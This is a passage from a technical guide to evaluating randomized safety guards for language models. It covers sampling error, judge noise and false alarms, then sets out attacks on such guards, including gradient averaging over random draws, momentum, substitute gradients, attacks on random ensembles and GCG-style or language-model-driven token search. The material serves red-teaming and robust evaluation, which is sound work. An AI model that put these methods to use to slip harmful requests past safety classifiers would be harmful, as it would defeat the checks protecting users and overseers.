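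Ten calls on each of 30 requests provide much less evidence than one call on each of 300. Suppose the guard missed 9.5% of such requests on every call and never missed the rest. A random sample of 30 would still have a 5% chance of containing none of the requests it misses, and the evaluator would then see 300 calls without a miss. The 95% upper bound on the average miss rate is therefore about 9.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 different requests would give.

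Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. For a safety claim, the extra width seems acceptable because the exact interval's coverage never falls below its stated confidence level. With zero misses in 300 calls, the choice hardly matters, since the Wilson interval's upper limit is 1.3%.

### Small, related and inconsistent test sets

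Many safety evaluations use too few requests to support the comparisons drawn from them. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) found that the common sets of harmful prompts hold only 100 to 500 each. Researchers often use subsets of 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, and in many cases hardly explain how they chose them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%, before accounting for any randomness in the model or the guard.

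Beyer and colleagues accept that small prompt sets can reveal a large effect with little compute. A small set is enough to show that SmoothLLM stops most of GCG's suffixes, but detecting a five-point difference between two guards takes a larger one.

Similar requests give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. This is often a problem in safety tests, because evaluators put the same harmful request into many jailbreak templates. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on grade-school mathematics, using sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of a model's score across sets was 2.7 points when each problem in a set came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates.

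The textbook formula multiplies the variance by 1 + (v − 1)ρ, where v is the number of variants per source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the mathematics problems, so 100 problems from ten templates give about as much precision as 13 unrelated ones. For programming tasks grouped by software project, ρ was typically 0.034, so 100 tasks in groups of ten would give about as much precision as 77 unrelated ones. A pilot is needed before assuming either value for harmful requests. The safest course is to use many distinct requests and, when several attack texts share a request, to average their results and compute the error bar from the per-request averages.

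Differences in set-up can matter as much as sampling error. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 with several reasonable choices of chat template, token filter and numerical precision, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the system prompt, the rate was 47%. Against Llama 2, failing to account for a single whitespace token at the start of the model's answers cut GCG's success rate from 91% to 63%. A difference between a new guard's result and a published figure may therefore come from such details instead of the guard, so an evaluator should rerun the older guard on the same requests with the same code.

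Running both guards on the same requests also allows their results to be compared request by request, which cancels much of the difficulty the guards share. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on a programming test with 164 questions, two models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant when each model answered each question once and had separate error bars. Either pairing the results or averaging many answers per question lowered this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

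A paired comparison should be useful for comparing a randomized guard with its deterministic counterpart, which is the same guard with its random choices fixed in advance. For each request, the evaluator subtracts one guard's miss rate from the other's. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √R, where R is the number of requests. The deterministic guard's result depends on which choices were fixed, so it is better to fix them several times and average the results.

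### Variation and error in the judge

A judge that samples its output can give different answers for the same result. This inconsistency adds a third term to the variance, J/(R × r × j), where j is the number of times the judge reads each result and J is the average variance of one reading of a fixed result. In some evaluations, the judge reads each attack text only once, to decide whether it is still harmful, and the evaluator applies that reading to all r verdicts on the text. Increasing r then does not reduce the judge's error.

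In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how much the judge's randomness can change a result. They ran four attacks on five open-weight chatbots with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two sizes of Llama Guard as judges. TAP and Crescendo, like PAIR, use a second language model to develop the prompt, and Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 random alterations of a request.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten, instead of one out of one, lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 points in the 11 combinations they tested. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge's temperature at zero, its verdicts never changed and both rules gave the same rate. Raising the temperature to one lowered success by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop was for Crescendo with ten verdicts required, from 86% to 32%. (The paper's introduction describes the 54-point change as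 a rise in the single-verdict rate, but the detailed results report a fall.)

The exact sizes are uncertain because the prompt set was small. Monteuuis and colleagues refer to ten prompts, each attacked with five random seeds, when discussing the results, but an appendix gives the number of prompts as 1,000. Ten prompts would mean 50 runs per combination. The exact confidence interval around PAIR's 80% would then run from 66% to 90% even if the runs were independent, which five runs on the same prompt are not. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since requiring more harmful verdicts can only lower the count.

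Counting an answer as harmful only when all ten verdicts agree is also biased, because a judge that labels a plainly harmful answer correctly 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that a single verdict overstates success by 12 to 24 points therefore doesn't follow. For estimating how many answers are harmful, averaging the ten verdicts wastes less information than requiring them all to agree, and having people check the borderline answers is better still.

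Averaging verdicts or setting the temperature to zero doesn't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance on average. The test was unusually hard because every harmless answer in it had already fooled one judge, so these judges may do much better on a typical mix of answers. But the answers came from standard attacks, and an attack that searches until a judge marks an answer as harmful will keep finding harmless answers that fool the judge.

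Schwinn and colleagues correct for answers wrongly judged harmful by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its harmful verdicts that people confirm. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful. The correction ignores harmful answers that the judge missed, so it can make the success rate too low. Using a panel of judges didn't reliably fix the problem, because on some requests the judges were almost unanimous but wrong.

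Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check about 100 results for each new attack or defence. If the judge is right on 90 of them, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 82% to 95%. That is narrow enough to detect a broken judge but too wide to establish a difference of a few percentage points between two guards.

### Attacks chosen on lucky draws

An attack usually tries many texts and keeps the one that scored best. Against a randomized guard, the best score comes partly from the text and partly from luck. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 rewrites of a request and runs the guard ten times on each, and every rewrite has a true miss probability of 10%. The best one will typically get through five times out of ten. An evaluator who reports that score will overestimate the miss probability by a factor of five. Running the guard 100 more times on the same text would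 produce about ten misses.

Luck can also hide a strong attack. If one of the 1,000 rewrites had a miss probability of 40%, it would rank first only about a quarter of the time, because one of the many weaker rewrites would often score higher by chance. The evaluator would usually select a weaker rewrite, and an unbiased retest of it would make the guard look stronger than it is.

A second round reduces both problems. Retesting the best 100 rewrites on 100 draws each doubles the number of verdicts, from 10,000 to 20,000, but raises the chance of finding the strong rewrite to about 85%. Even then, the top rewrite's second-round score is biased upward. If all 100 retested rewrites had a true miss probability of 10%, the best of them would score about 18%. The evaluator should therefore use the search only to choose the rewrite, and calculate the reported rate from new draws. If the guard accepts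 a random seed, the final test needs seeds that were not used in the search.

The evaluator has to fix the final text and the number of fresh verdicts before the retest. Retesting until the result looks good, or switching to another text after a disappointing score, reintroduces selection bias. A developer who tries 20 settings of a defence and reports the one with the fewest misses introduces the same kind of bias, but in the guard's favour.

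In experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues, when attacks accepted a prompt after a single harmful verdict, success fell by 12 to 24 points as the final test went from requiring one harmful verdict to requiring ten. When the attacks accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row, most of that decline disappeared, and success under the ten-verdict test was 12 to 30 points higher than with single-verdict selection. Many of the prompts accepted on one verdict had succeeded by chance.

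If an attack used a judge's verdicts to choose its text, that text may fool the judge, and new draws from the guard won't reveal this. A different judge, or a person, should check the final text.

### False alarms

The evaluator should measure false alarms on benign text with the same number of copies and the same threshold used to measure misses. Suppose the masking guard flags a text when at least 3 of its 11 copies are flagged, instead of 6. If each copy of a harmful text has a 40% chance of being flagged, the lower threshold raises the detection rate from 25% to 88%. But if each copy of a harmless text has a 10% chance of being flagged, it also raises the false alarm rate from 0.03% to 9%. Measuring detection at the lower threshold and false alarms at the higher one would give 88% and 0.03%, a combination that neither threshold achieves.

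Changing the number of copies also changes how often a harmless text sets off an alarm, and the direction depends on the text. If the classifier flags 30% of a text's copies, the text sets off an alarm 30% of the time with one copy, 8% with a majority vote of 11 and almost never with a vote of 101. If it flags more than half, extra copies make alarms more frequent. The evaluator can't infer the deployed guard's false alarm rate from a test with fewer copies. Testing with a fixed seed is also unreliable, since it can make an occasional alarm occur every time or never.

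Benign texts need no attack, so adding one takes little extra work, and an evaluation should collect one verdict on each of many texts. Repeated verdicts on the same text are useful mainly for finding out whether false alarms fall on a few texts every time or on many texts occasionally. This matters to users because asking a harmless question again can get past an occasional false alarm but not one that happens every time.

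The evaluator needs ordinary traffic to estimate how often users will meet a false alarm, and difficult harmless prompts to find out what causes them. XSTest, a set of 250 such prompts, includes a question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops. Beyer and colleagues warn that some larger sets contain prompts that are not clearly a mistake to flag, such as a request for help writing an email that resembles a phishing attempt. The evaluator should report a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of text, because a combined rate describes neither typical use nor the hard cases.

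Confirming a low false alarm rate takes a large sample. If a guard raises no alarms on 250 harmless prompts, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is still 1.2%. An evaluator would need about 6,000 benign texts with no alarms to show that the rate on ordinary traffic is below 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system flags.

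## Averaging attack gradients over random transformations

A weak attack gives a poor estimate of a guard's robustness, however precisely the miss rate is measured. A gradient from a single draw partly reflects random choices that the guard won't repeat, so white-box attacks on randomized classifiers usually start by averaging gradients over many draws, which Athalye and colleagues call Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The published experiments discussed below were all on image classifiers, so their success rates don't predict how a text guard will do, but the mathematics applies to any guard whose score changes smoothly with its input.

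### The objective and its gradient

Let θ stand for the random choices in one draw, and t(x, θ) for the altered copy that they produce. In the running example, θ is the list of tokens to mask. The attacker picks a loss h(x, θ) that falls as the guard comes closer to missing the copy, and looks for a permitted input that minimises the average loss:

H(x) = E[h(x, θ)], with θ drawn from the defence's distribution p(θ).

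The simplest loss is the classifier's score for the copy, f(t(x, θ)), which makes H(x) the smoothed score g(x). Computing H exactly is infeasible, but the attacker can compute the gradient of h for any single draw. Gradient averaging relies on swapping the order of two operations:

∇H(x) = ∇E[h(x, θ)] = E[∇h(x, θ)].

The swap requires that p(θ) doesn't depend on x, that h has no jumps as x changes, and that the slope of h stays below a bound whose average over the draws is finite.

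The masking guard's distribution doesn't depend on the text, because the guard masks every token with probability 0.25 whatever the text contains. A guard that masked the most important tokens more often would violate this requirement, and so does a paraphraser, whose rewrites depend on the original wording. Changing x then also changes how likely each draw is, which adds a term:

∇H(x) = E[∇h(x, θ)] + E[h(x, θ) · ∇ log p(θ|x)].

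An attacker can estimate both terms from the same random draws, although the estimate of the added term tends to be noisy. An attack can still succeed without an exact gradient. For example, one image defence switched off neurons with probabilities that depended on how strongly the image activated them, and Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0%.

A different problem arises when the output jumps instead of changing smoothly. Suppose a guard adds random noise to a number x and flags the result if it is positive. The probability of a flag rises smoothly with x, so it has a useful gradient. But each individual flag is either 0 or 1, and its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so averaging the gradients of many flags also gives zero. The attacker should therefore use the scores that the classifier computes before it applies the threshold.

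For text, the attacker takes the gradient with respect to the token embeddings. Hase and colleagues add their noise to the embeddings, so the gradient passes straight through it. Masking replaces a token's embedding with that of a mask symbol, so the token's gradient is zero in the copies where it is masked. Each token stays visible in about three quarters of the copies, so averaging over them still gives it a gradient. SmoothLLM changes random characters before the text is tokenized, and these changes have no gradient.

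### The attack, step by step

The estimate from m draws is

G(x) = (1/m) · Σ ∇h(x, θ_j), where j runs from 1 to m.

Its average over all possible draws is the true gradient, and its variance falls in proportion to 1/m. For an input that can change by small amounts, such as an image or a set of embeddings, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from the original input, or from a random permitted point near it.
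2. Make m fresh draws of the defence's random choices and apply each one to the current input.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each altered copy and average the m gradients.
4. Move the input a small distance α against the average. Image attacks often use only the sign of each component, so that every pixel moves by the same amount.
5. If the input has left the permitted region, return it to the nearest permitted point.
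6. Repeat from step 2 until the attack has made k steps, then measure the miss probability on new draws.

With m = 1, this is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on deterministic classifiers. Text attacks have to replace PGD's small gradient steps with a search over token swaps.

Fresh draws at each step are important because an attack that reuses the same m draws will find an input that works on those draws and perhaps on few others. The number of draws per step, m, doesn't have to match the number of copies per verdict, n. When the per-copy detection rate falls, a vote over 11 independent copies misses the text more often, so the attacker can optimize against single copies and ignore the vote until the final measurement.

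### How many draws per step

One draw's gradient is the true gradient plus noise. Suppose the noise is R times as long as the true gradient and spread over many dimensions, so that it is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. Averaging m draws divides the length of the noise by √m, and the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly

1/√(1 + R²/m).

A cosine of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. For noise ten times as long as the true gradient (R = 10), the formula gives:

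| Draws per step (m) | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |

Going from 100 draws to 1,000 takes ten times the computing and raises the cosine by about a third.

The evaluator can estimate R by averaging the gradients in two separate batches of draws at the same input and taking the cosine between the two averages. Both averages contain noise, so the expected cosine is about 1/(1 + R²/m), where m is the size of each batch. If two averages of 100 draws have a cosine of 0.5, R is about 10.

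A poor direction at each step doesn't necessarily ruin the attack. With R = 10 and m = 1, a step of length α moves the input about 0.1α in the right direction and almost α sideways. The sideways movements are unrelated from one step to the next, so they partly cancel. After 100 steps, the attack has advanced about 10α and drifted sideways by about 10α, so its total movement has a cosine of 0.71 with the true gradient. A single step that averaged 100 draws would have the same cosine. In effect, the attack averages across its steps, provided they are small enough that the true gradient stays nearly constant over many of them.

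Theory even favours m = 1 when an attack takes k steps, averages m gradients at each, and has a fixed total of k × m gradients. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) cites a result for smooth, convex objectives. After k steps of a suitable size, the error is of order 1/k + σ/√k, where σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimate. Averaging m draws divides σ by √m, so the second term becomes σ/√(k × m). That term is constant when k × m is fixed, and 1/k is smallest when m = 1. But neural networks aren't convex, and the result doesn't cover attacks that use only the signs of the gradient, so the best m has to be found by experiment.

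### One draw per step against published defences

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) ran that experiment on image classifiers in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. They first attacked a simple defence that rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Each attack used 50 gradients per picture, either in ten steps that each averaged over five random rotations or in 50 steps with one rotation each. Both attacks succeeded on every picture. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, both succeeded on 99.0% of pictures.

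They then took five published defences that earlier researchers had broken with gradient averaging, and repeated the attacks with m = 1.

| Defence | Original attack (k × m) | Success | One draw per step (k × m) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops (Guo and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 × 1 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 × 1 | 100% |
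| Random switching off of neurons | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 × 1 | 100% |
| Activation function with jumps | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 × 1 | 98.4% |
| Detector that tests pictures with noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 × 1 | 96.1% |

Only the attacks on the noise detector used equal numbers of gradients. In the other four rows, the attack with one draw per step used 2.5 to 150 times fewer gradients. Gao and colleagues reduced the step size for the random crops, the activation function and the detector, and ran more steps against the last two. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* adds that the defence with the unusual activation function isn't random. The original attackers had added their own noise to smooth out its jumps.

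Most of these defences were therefore not random enough for an attack to need gradient averaging. Gao and colleagues recommend starting with a standard attack and adding averaging afterwards, which also shows how capable an attacker must be to break the defence.

Averaging more draws per step (a larger m) helped against heavier noise. Gao and colleagues tested a classifier that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to pixel values between 0 and 1. The attack again had to produce a particular wrong label. With 1,000 gradients per picture, it succeeded 40.3% of the time when it took 100 steps with ten draws each, and 34.8% of the time when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each. With half as much noise, one draw per step worked well given enough steps.

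The step size should be tuned separately for each m, the number of draws averaged per step. Attacks with one draw per step worked best with small steps, while attacks that averaged several draws worked best with larger ones, probably because a more accurate direction allows a longer move. An evaluator who varies m but fixes the step size may conclude that averaging is useless or essential when the result is due to a badly chosen step size.

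A graphics processor with spare memory can compute many draws in parallel, so raising m may add little running time, whereas steps have to run one after another. A text attack can't take very small steps, because it either replaces a token or leaves it alone. Less of the gradient noise therefore cancels across steps, so a text attack probably needs a larger m than an image attack with equally noisy gradients.

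### Momentum

Momentum reuses the gradients from earlier steps. The attack keeps a running total v, updates it at each step to μ·v + G(x), where μ is between 0 and 1, and moves the input according to v. If the true gradient stays constant, μ = 0.9 reduces the noise as much as averaging 19 draws, and μ = 0.99 as much as averaging 199. With noise ten times as long as the gradient and one draw per step, the expected cosine between v and the true gradient rises from 0.10 without momentum to 0.40 with μ = 0.9 and 0.82 with μ = 0.99. But if the input moves quickly, v includes old gradients that were computed far from the current input.

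Sitawarin and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser mattered a great deal against one defence, although Athalye and colleagues had written in 2018 that it matters far less than using an iterative attack at all. Sitawarin and colleagues studied a version of BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), which applies a random selection of image transformations in random order, and tuned it to be as robust as they could. Ordinary gradient averaging with ten draws per step reduced its accuracy on a ten-class set of photographs from 89% to 71%, while their own attack reduced it to 6%.

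The new attack used a different loss and gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. Its third addition was AggMo, an optimiser that combines several momentum terms with different values of μ, because the best single value varied between settings. Without momentum, the other two additions left the defence 51% accurate. AggMo alone brought accuracy down to 23%, though more slowly than the full attack. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, the full attack reduced accuracy to 30%, only four points below the 34% reached with ordinary averaging.

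The attack on the photographs needed more than a thousand steps before the accuracy levelled off. An evaluator who stopped after the 40 or 100 steps that are often enough for a deterministic classifier would have overestimated the defence's robustness.

Another mistake is to stop attacking an image at the first misclassification, since a randomized classifier may have made that error by chance. AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks, usually stops this way. Even with ten-draw averaging, it left the same defence 85% accurate, so it was weaker than the plain averaging attack.

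In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) combined averaging with a single momentum term. They attacked the original BaRT, including transformations that have no gradient. With ten transformations, the strongest version of their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 23.2%, while two standard attacks left it at 59.5% or more. A later table lists 43.5% as the accuracy under the best attack, but that figure is close to the result for a weaker version of their attack, so it overstates the defence's robustness.

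### What to average

The loss determines which candidate texts the attack prefers. Suppose a guard chooses between the words "safe" and "unsafe" at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to them. It can then flag a masked copy once and miss the same copy the next time. Let q be its chance of missing a given copy, and compare three candidate texts:

- **A** has q = 0.5 on every draw.
- **B** has q = 0.9 on eight draws in ten and 0.001 on the other two.
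- **C** has q = 0.1 on eight draws in ten and 0.999 on the other two.

| | A | B | C | Preferred by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of q | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.28 | Highest: B |
| Mean of −log q | 0.69 | 1.47 | 1.84 | Lowest: A |
| Mean of −log(1 − q) | 0.69 | 1.84 | 1.47 | Highest: B, then C |
| Mean log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)) | 0 | 0.38 | −0.38 | Highest: B |
| Chance that a vote of 11 copies misses | 50% | 94% | 6% | |

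Both logarithmic losses are called log loss or cross-entropy, but they distort the ranking in opposite ways. An attack that aims for the label "safe" minimises −log q. This ranks A above B because the two draws on which B's q is near 0 each have a loss of 6.9, which outweighs the low losses on the other eight. An attack that aims to avoid the label "unsafe" maximises −log(1 − q). This ranks C above A because the two draws on which C's q is near 1 dominate the average. The mean log-odds gives the right order here, but extreme values can distort it too. If q were 0.00001 on B's two worst draws, B's mean log-odds would fall to −0.54, below A's, while its mean q would remain 0.72.

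For most purposes the attacker should maximise the mean of q. When the guard classifies one copy, that mean is the miss probability. When it takes a majority vote over n fresh copies, a text with a higher mean is also more likely to be missed. The three definitions of success for a fixed text (the mean miss rate, at least one miss in N verdicts and a miss on all r verdicts) rank texts the same way, since each rises with the miss probability of a single verdict.

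If an attacker keeps resubmitting one text to a guard that makes fresh random draws, the best text is the one with the highest miss probability, even when one miss in several trials counts as success. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that the best attack would be very different under that rule, which can be true if the attacker sends a different text each time. The rule also changes when to stop optimizing a text, because an attacker with many retries can move on to another request once the miss probability is moderately high.

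The mean of −log q suits a different kind of guard, one that reuses a fixed set of masks and flags a text if it flags any masked copy. The chance of getting past this guard is the product of the q values, and minimising the mean of −log q maximises that product. With ten masks, A would get through about once in 1,000 attempts and B about four times in ten million.

Many guards apply a fixed threshold to each copy's score, which makes q either 0 or 1 and leaves no gradient to follow. The attacker can replace the threshold with a steep, smooth curve centred on the same score. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) uses a similar approach to attack image classifiers that vote over noisy copies. It describes attacking the vote directly as ill-behaved and instead attacks the classifier's average probabilities, which produced images that also fooled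 the vote.

A loss that ranks finished candidates correctly can still guide the search poorly. Each copy's gradient is the gradient of its log-odds multiplied by a weight, which is q(1 − q) for the mean of q, 1 − q for the mean of −log q, and 1 for the mean log-odds. When a guard is almost certain that a copy is harmful, with q = 0.001, these weights are about 0.001, 0.999 and 1. Most copies are like this at the start of an attack, so an attack on the mean of q gets hardly any gradient from them.

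This may explain why experiments disagree about what to average. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that, for attacks that tried to make several image classifiers output a particular label at once, averaging the losses worked better than averaging the probabilities when both ran for the same number of steps. The mean loss is also a safe target because it is an upper bound on the loss of the mean probability (−log E[q] ≤ E[−log q]), so reducing it lowers that bound. Sitawarin and colleagues found the reverse for attacks against random image transformations. Averaging the log loss was the weakest of the four methods, and averaging the probabilities before taking the loss was better. The two strongest methods averaged the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, and also had less noisy gradients.

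To avoid relying on any one of these losses, an evaluator can search with the log loss or the log-odds, save the best candidates, and choose the one with the highest miss rate under the guard's real decision rule. The evaluator then needs to measure the chosen text's miss rate again on new random draws.

### Steps that have no gradient

Some random transformations have no gradient, or one that is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues handle these with a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to compute the score, but replaces the transformation with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the transformation changes its input only slightly, the replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues found that when the smooth function was also used to compute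 the score, the attack was much less effective, or failed completely, because it was then working against a different defence.

Using a substitute can weaken an attack. BaRT's designers had trained small neural networks to imitate its transformations and used the networks' gradients to test the defence. Sitawarin and colleagues compared those gradients with alternatives in the same 40-step averaging attack. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Without an attack, the accuracy was 87% to 88%.

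| Gradient used | Only transformations with gradients | Nearly all of BaRT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 26.1% | not available |
| Exact where possible, otherwise trained substitutes | not applicable | 25.2% |
| Identity function | 41.3% | 36.5% |
| Trained substitutes for most transformations | 65.3% | 52.3% |

The trained substitutes worked less well than treating the transformations as if they changed nothing. One reason is that each output pixel of a substitute network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network couldn't reproduce a crop that moves parts of the picture much further. The designers had also trained the networks on untouched pictures, but during the attack the networks received partly transformed ones. And because BaRT applies several transformations in a row, one bad substitute could make the gradient wrong for the whole sequence.

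This technique suits some text defences better than others. Masking needs no substitute function. For a defence that replaces words with synonyms one for one, the identity function is a reasonable substitute, since each output word corresponds to an input word with a similar meaning. Character changes are harder because one altered letter can split a word into several tokens, so the positions no longer match. A paraphraser may reorder or merge sentences, which leaves the identity function without a clear meaning. For those defences, an attack that changes the text and measures the effect on the score is likely to be more reliable than one that uses a gradient computed through a substitute function.

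Before relying on a substitute, the evaluator can make a few dozen small changes to the input and compare the predicted change in the average score with the measured one. If the two are unrelated, the gradient is useless for that guard, and taking more draws won't help.

### Guards that choose between several models

Gradient averaging can fail even when the attacker computes the average exactly. For example, a defence might pick one of two linear classifiers at random with equal probability. Suppose the input is 0.8 units from each classifier's decision boundary, the two boundaries lie in perpendicular directions, and the attacker may move the input by one unit. Moving straight towards one boundary crosses it and fools the defence half the time. The average gradient points midway between the two directions, so moving one unit along it brings the input only 0.71 units closer to each boundary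 and fools neither classifier.

Running the attack for longer doesn't help, because the average loss is higher at the midway point than at the point that fools one classifier. If each classifier's log-odds equal the distance to its boundary, the average log loss is 0.65 at the midway point and 0.58 at the other.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that for linear classifiers, each step of the averaging attack is equivalent to a step against a single classifier that may not be in the ensemble. The attack can therefore miss a successful change to the input. They proposed an alternative, ARC, which attacks the classifiers one at a time. For each classifier, ARC estimates the direction and distance to the nearest decision boundary, proposes a move that would cross it, and keeps the move only if the ensemble's accuracy doesn't rise. When the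 classifiers are linear and all classify the original input correctly, ARC always finds a successful change if one exists.

One published defence picks between two neural networks at random. Under the averaging attack, a version of it was 61.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.7% for a single network that the defence's designers had trained on attacked pictures. This appeared to be a large improvement, but ARC reduced the pair's accuracy to 40.7%, below that of the single network. Sampling noise can't explain the difference between the two attacks, because the averaging attack used the exact average over both networks. Restarting the averaging attack from ten random points made it slightly weaker, leaving the pair 63.0% accurate. A different set of three networks was 43.4% accurate under the averaging attack and 14.9% accurate under ARC.

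The gap is sometimes smaller. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) compared attacks on nine sets of networks trained with three other methods. Averaging the losses and averaging the probabilities gave results within half a point of each other. An improved ARC, which visits the networks in random order, lowered accuracy by a further two to four points. But the choice of what to average can matter more than these results suggest. Dbouk and Shanbhag also note that other researchers had broken the original two-network defence by averaging probabilities instead of losses.

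Models that an attack has already fooled can also steer it away from better inputs. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) points out that this can happen when an attacker merges several linear classifiers by averaging their weights, because a classifier that already gives the wrong answer still contributes to the gradient. Adding up separate losses avoids this if each loss drops to zero once its classifier is wrong. Rathbun and colleagues instead give each model's gradient its own weight and adjust these gradient weights during the attack.

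The masking guard is also a kind of random ensemble, since each mask pattern produces a slightly different classifier. These versions share the same weights and receive mostly the same words, so their gradients should be more similar than those of separately trained models. An evaluator can check this by comparing the average gradients of different groups of mask draws, such as those that mask a particular word and those that leave it visible.

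For a guard that picks at random between separate models, the evaluator should also attack each model on its own and then measure how often each resulting text gets past the full guard. A text that fools only one of two equally likely models gets through half the time, so an attacker who submits it ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting it through at least once.

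## Searching for adversarial text under random preprocessing

An attacker has to change text by replacing a token, adding a word or rewriting a sentence, and can't follow the averaged gradient in small steps as an image attack does. The attacker can measure an edit's effect on the smoothed score only by running the guard on the new text. A randomized guard returns a different score on each draw, so much of the attacker's work is determining which of many candidate texts is better.

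### What the gradient can still do

A gradient can still suggest which tokens to try. If e(a) is the embedding of the current token and e(b) that of a possible replacement, the gradient predicts that the swap will change the average loss H by about

(e(b) − e(a)) · ∇H,

where ∇H is the averaged gradient at that position. One averaged gradient therefore ranks every replacement at every position. That is useful because a twenty-token suffix with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about a million single swaps. But the prediction is accurate only for short moves, and the embeddings of two tokens usually lie far apart. GCG uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

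Random masking adds noise both when the attacker makes a shortlist of candidates and when they choose from it. Averaging over many random masks corrects for the noise in the shortlist, but the attacker still has to choose from it by comparing scores on randomly masked copies.

Random character changes can split a word into several tokens, which shifts the position of every later token. If the attacker averages gradients by position, the twelfth gradient may belong to different words in different copies. The attacker could instead assign each gradient to the characters its token covers and average by character, but the gradient for a fragment of a word is a poor guide to which whole word would work better.

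Token boundaries can also ruin an attack on a deterministic defence. If a search places the tokens "wat" and "er" next to each other, the defence receives the text "water", which its tokenizer may turn into a single token. The search has then computed the loss on an input that the defence will never process. The evaluator can avoid this by converting every candidate to text and tokenizing it again exactly as the deployed system does. With a randomized defence, the evaluator has to do this after each random alteration, and once for each model if one repairs the text and another classifies it.

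Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, showed that getting just one such detail wrong can make a weak defence look strong. Their full attack on the chatbot Llama 3, behind a deterministic perplexity filter, succeeded 88.0% of the time. Success fell to 9.3% when they dropped only the requirement that tokens in the search match those in the final test, and to 8.0% when they dropped only the optimization through the whole pipeline.

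Gradients are even less useful against paraphrasing defences. The distribution of paraphrases depends on the input, which adds an extra term to the gradient. The attacker needs the paraphraser's weights to compute this term, and the estimate is likely to be very noisy for a long passage. It is usually simpler to treat the paraphraser and the guard as one unit, run each candidate through it several times and average the scores.

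### Four families of attack

Nasr and colleagues describe attacks on language models as a loop with four steps: propose candidate texts, score them, select the promising ones and update the search. They divide attacks into four families, which differ mainly in how they propose candidates.

| Family | Source of new candidates | What the evaluator needs from the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search | Token swaps that the gradient ranks highly | Weights, and gradients through every component or a good substitute |
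| Gradient-free search | Changes to earlier candidates, made at random or by a language model | Many queries; scores help, but verdicts are enough |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model that learns from the rewards its attacks earn | Many queries and a numerical reward |
| Human testers | People's own ideas, refined by trial and error | A convenient interface and a description of the defence |

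Gradient-guided search uses the most information but isn't always the strongest choice. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and they used one against only one of their twelve defences. It succeeded 96% of the time against that defence, while reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. Gradient-guided search can also require many queries. They note that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a suffix of only twenty tokens. Scoring each candidate on 20 draws would raise that to 5.12 million.

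Gradient-free search suits defences that change characters or paraphrase, because it needs only the final output. Nasr and colleagues had a language model propose eight candidates at a time, based on earlier attempts and their results. Success or failure alone doesn't show partial progress, so a second model rated each attempt from 1 to 10. The search kept a varied pool of candidates, sorted by length and diversity, instead of following a single best text. Against a randomized guard, a pool also makes one unlucky score less likely to end a promising line of attack.

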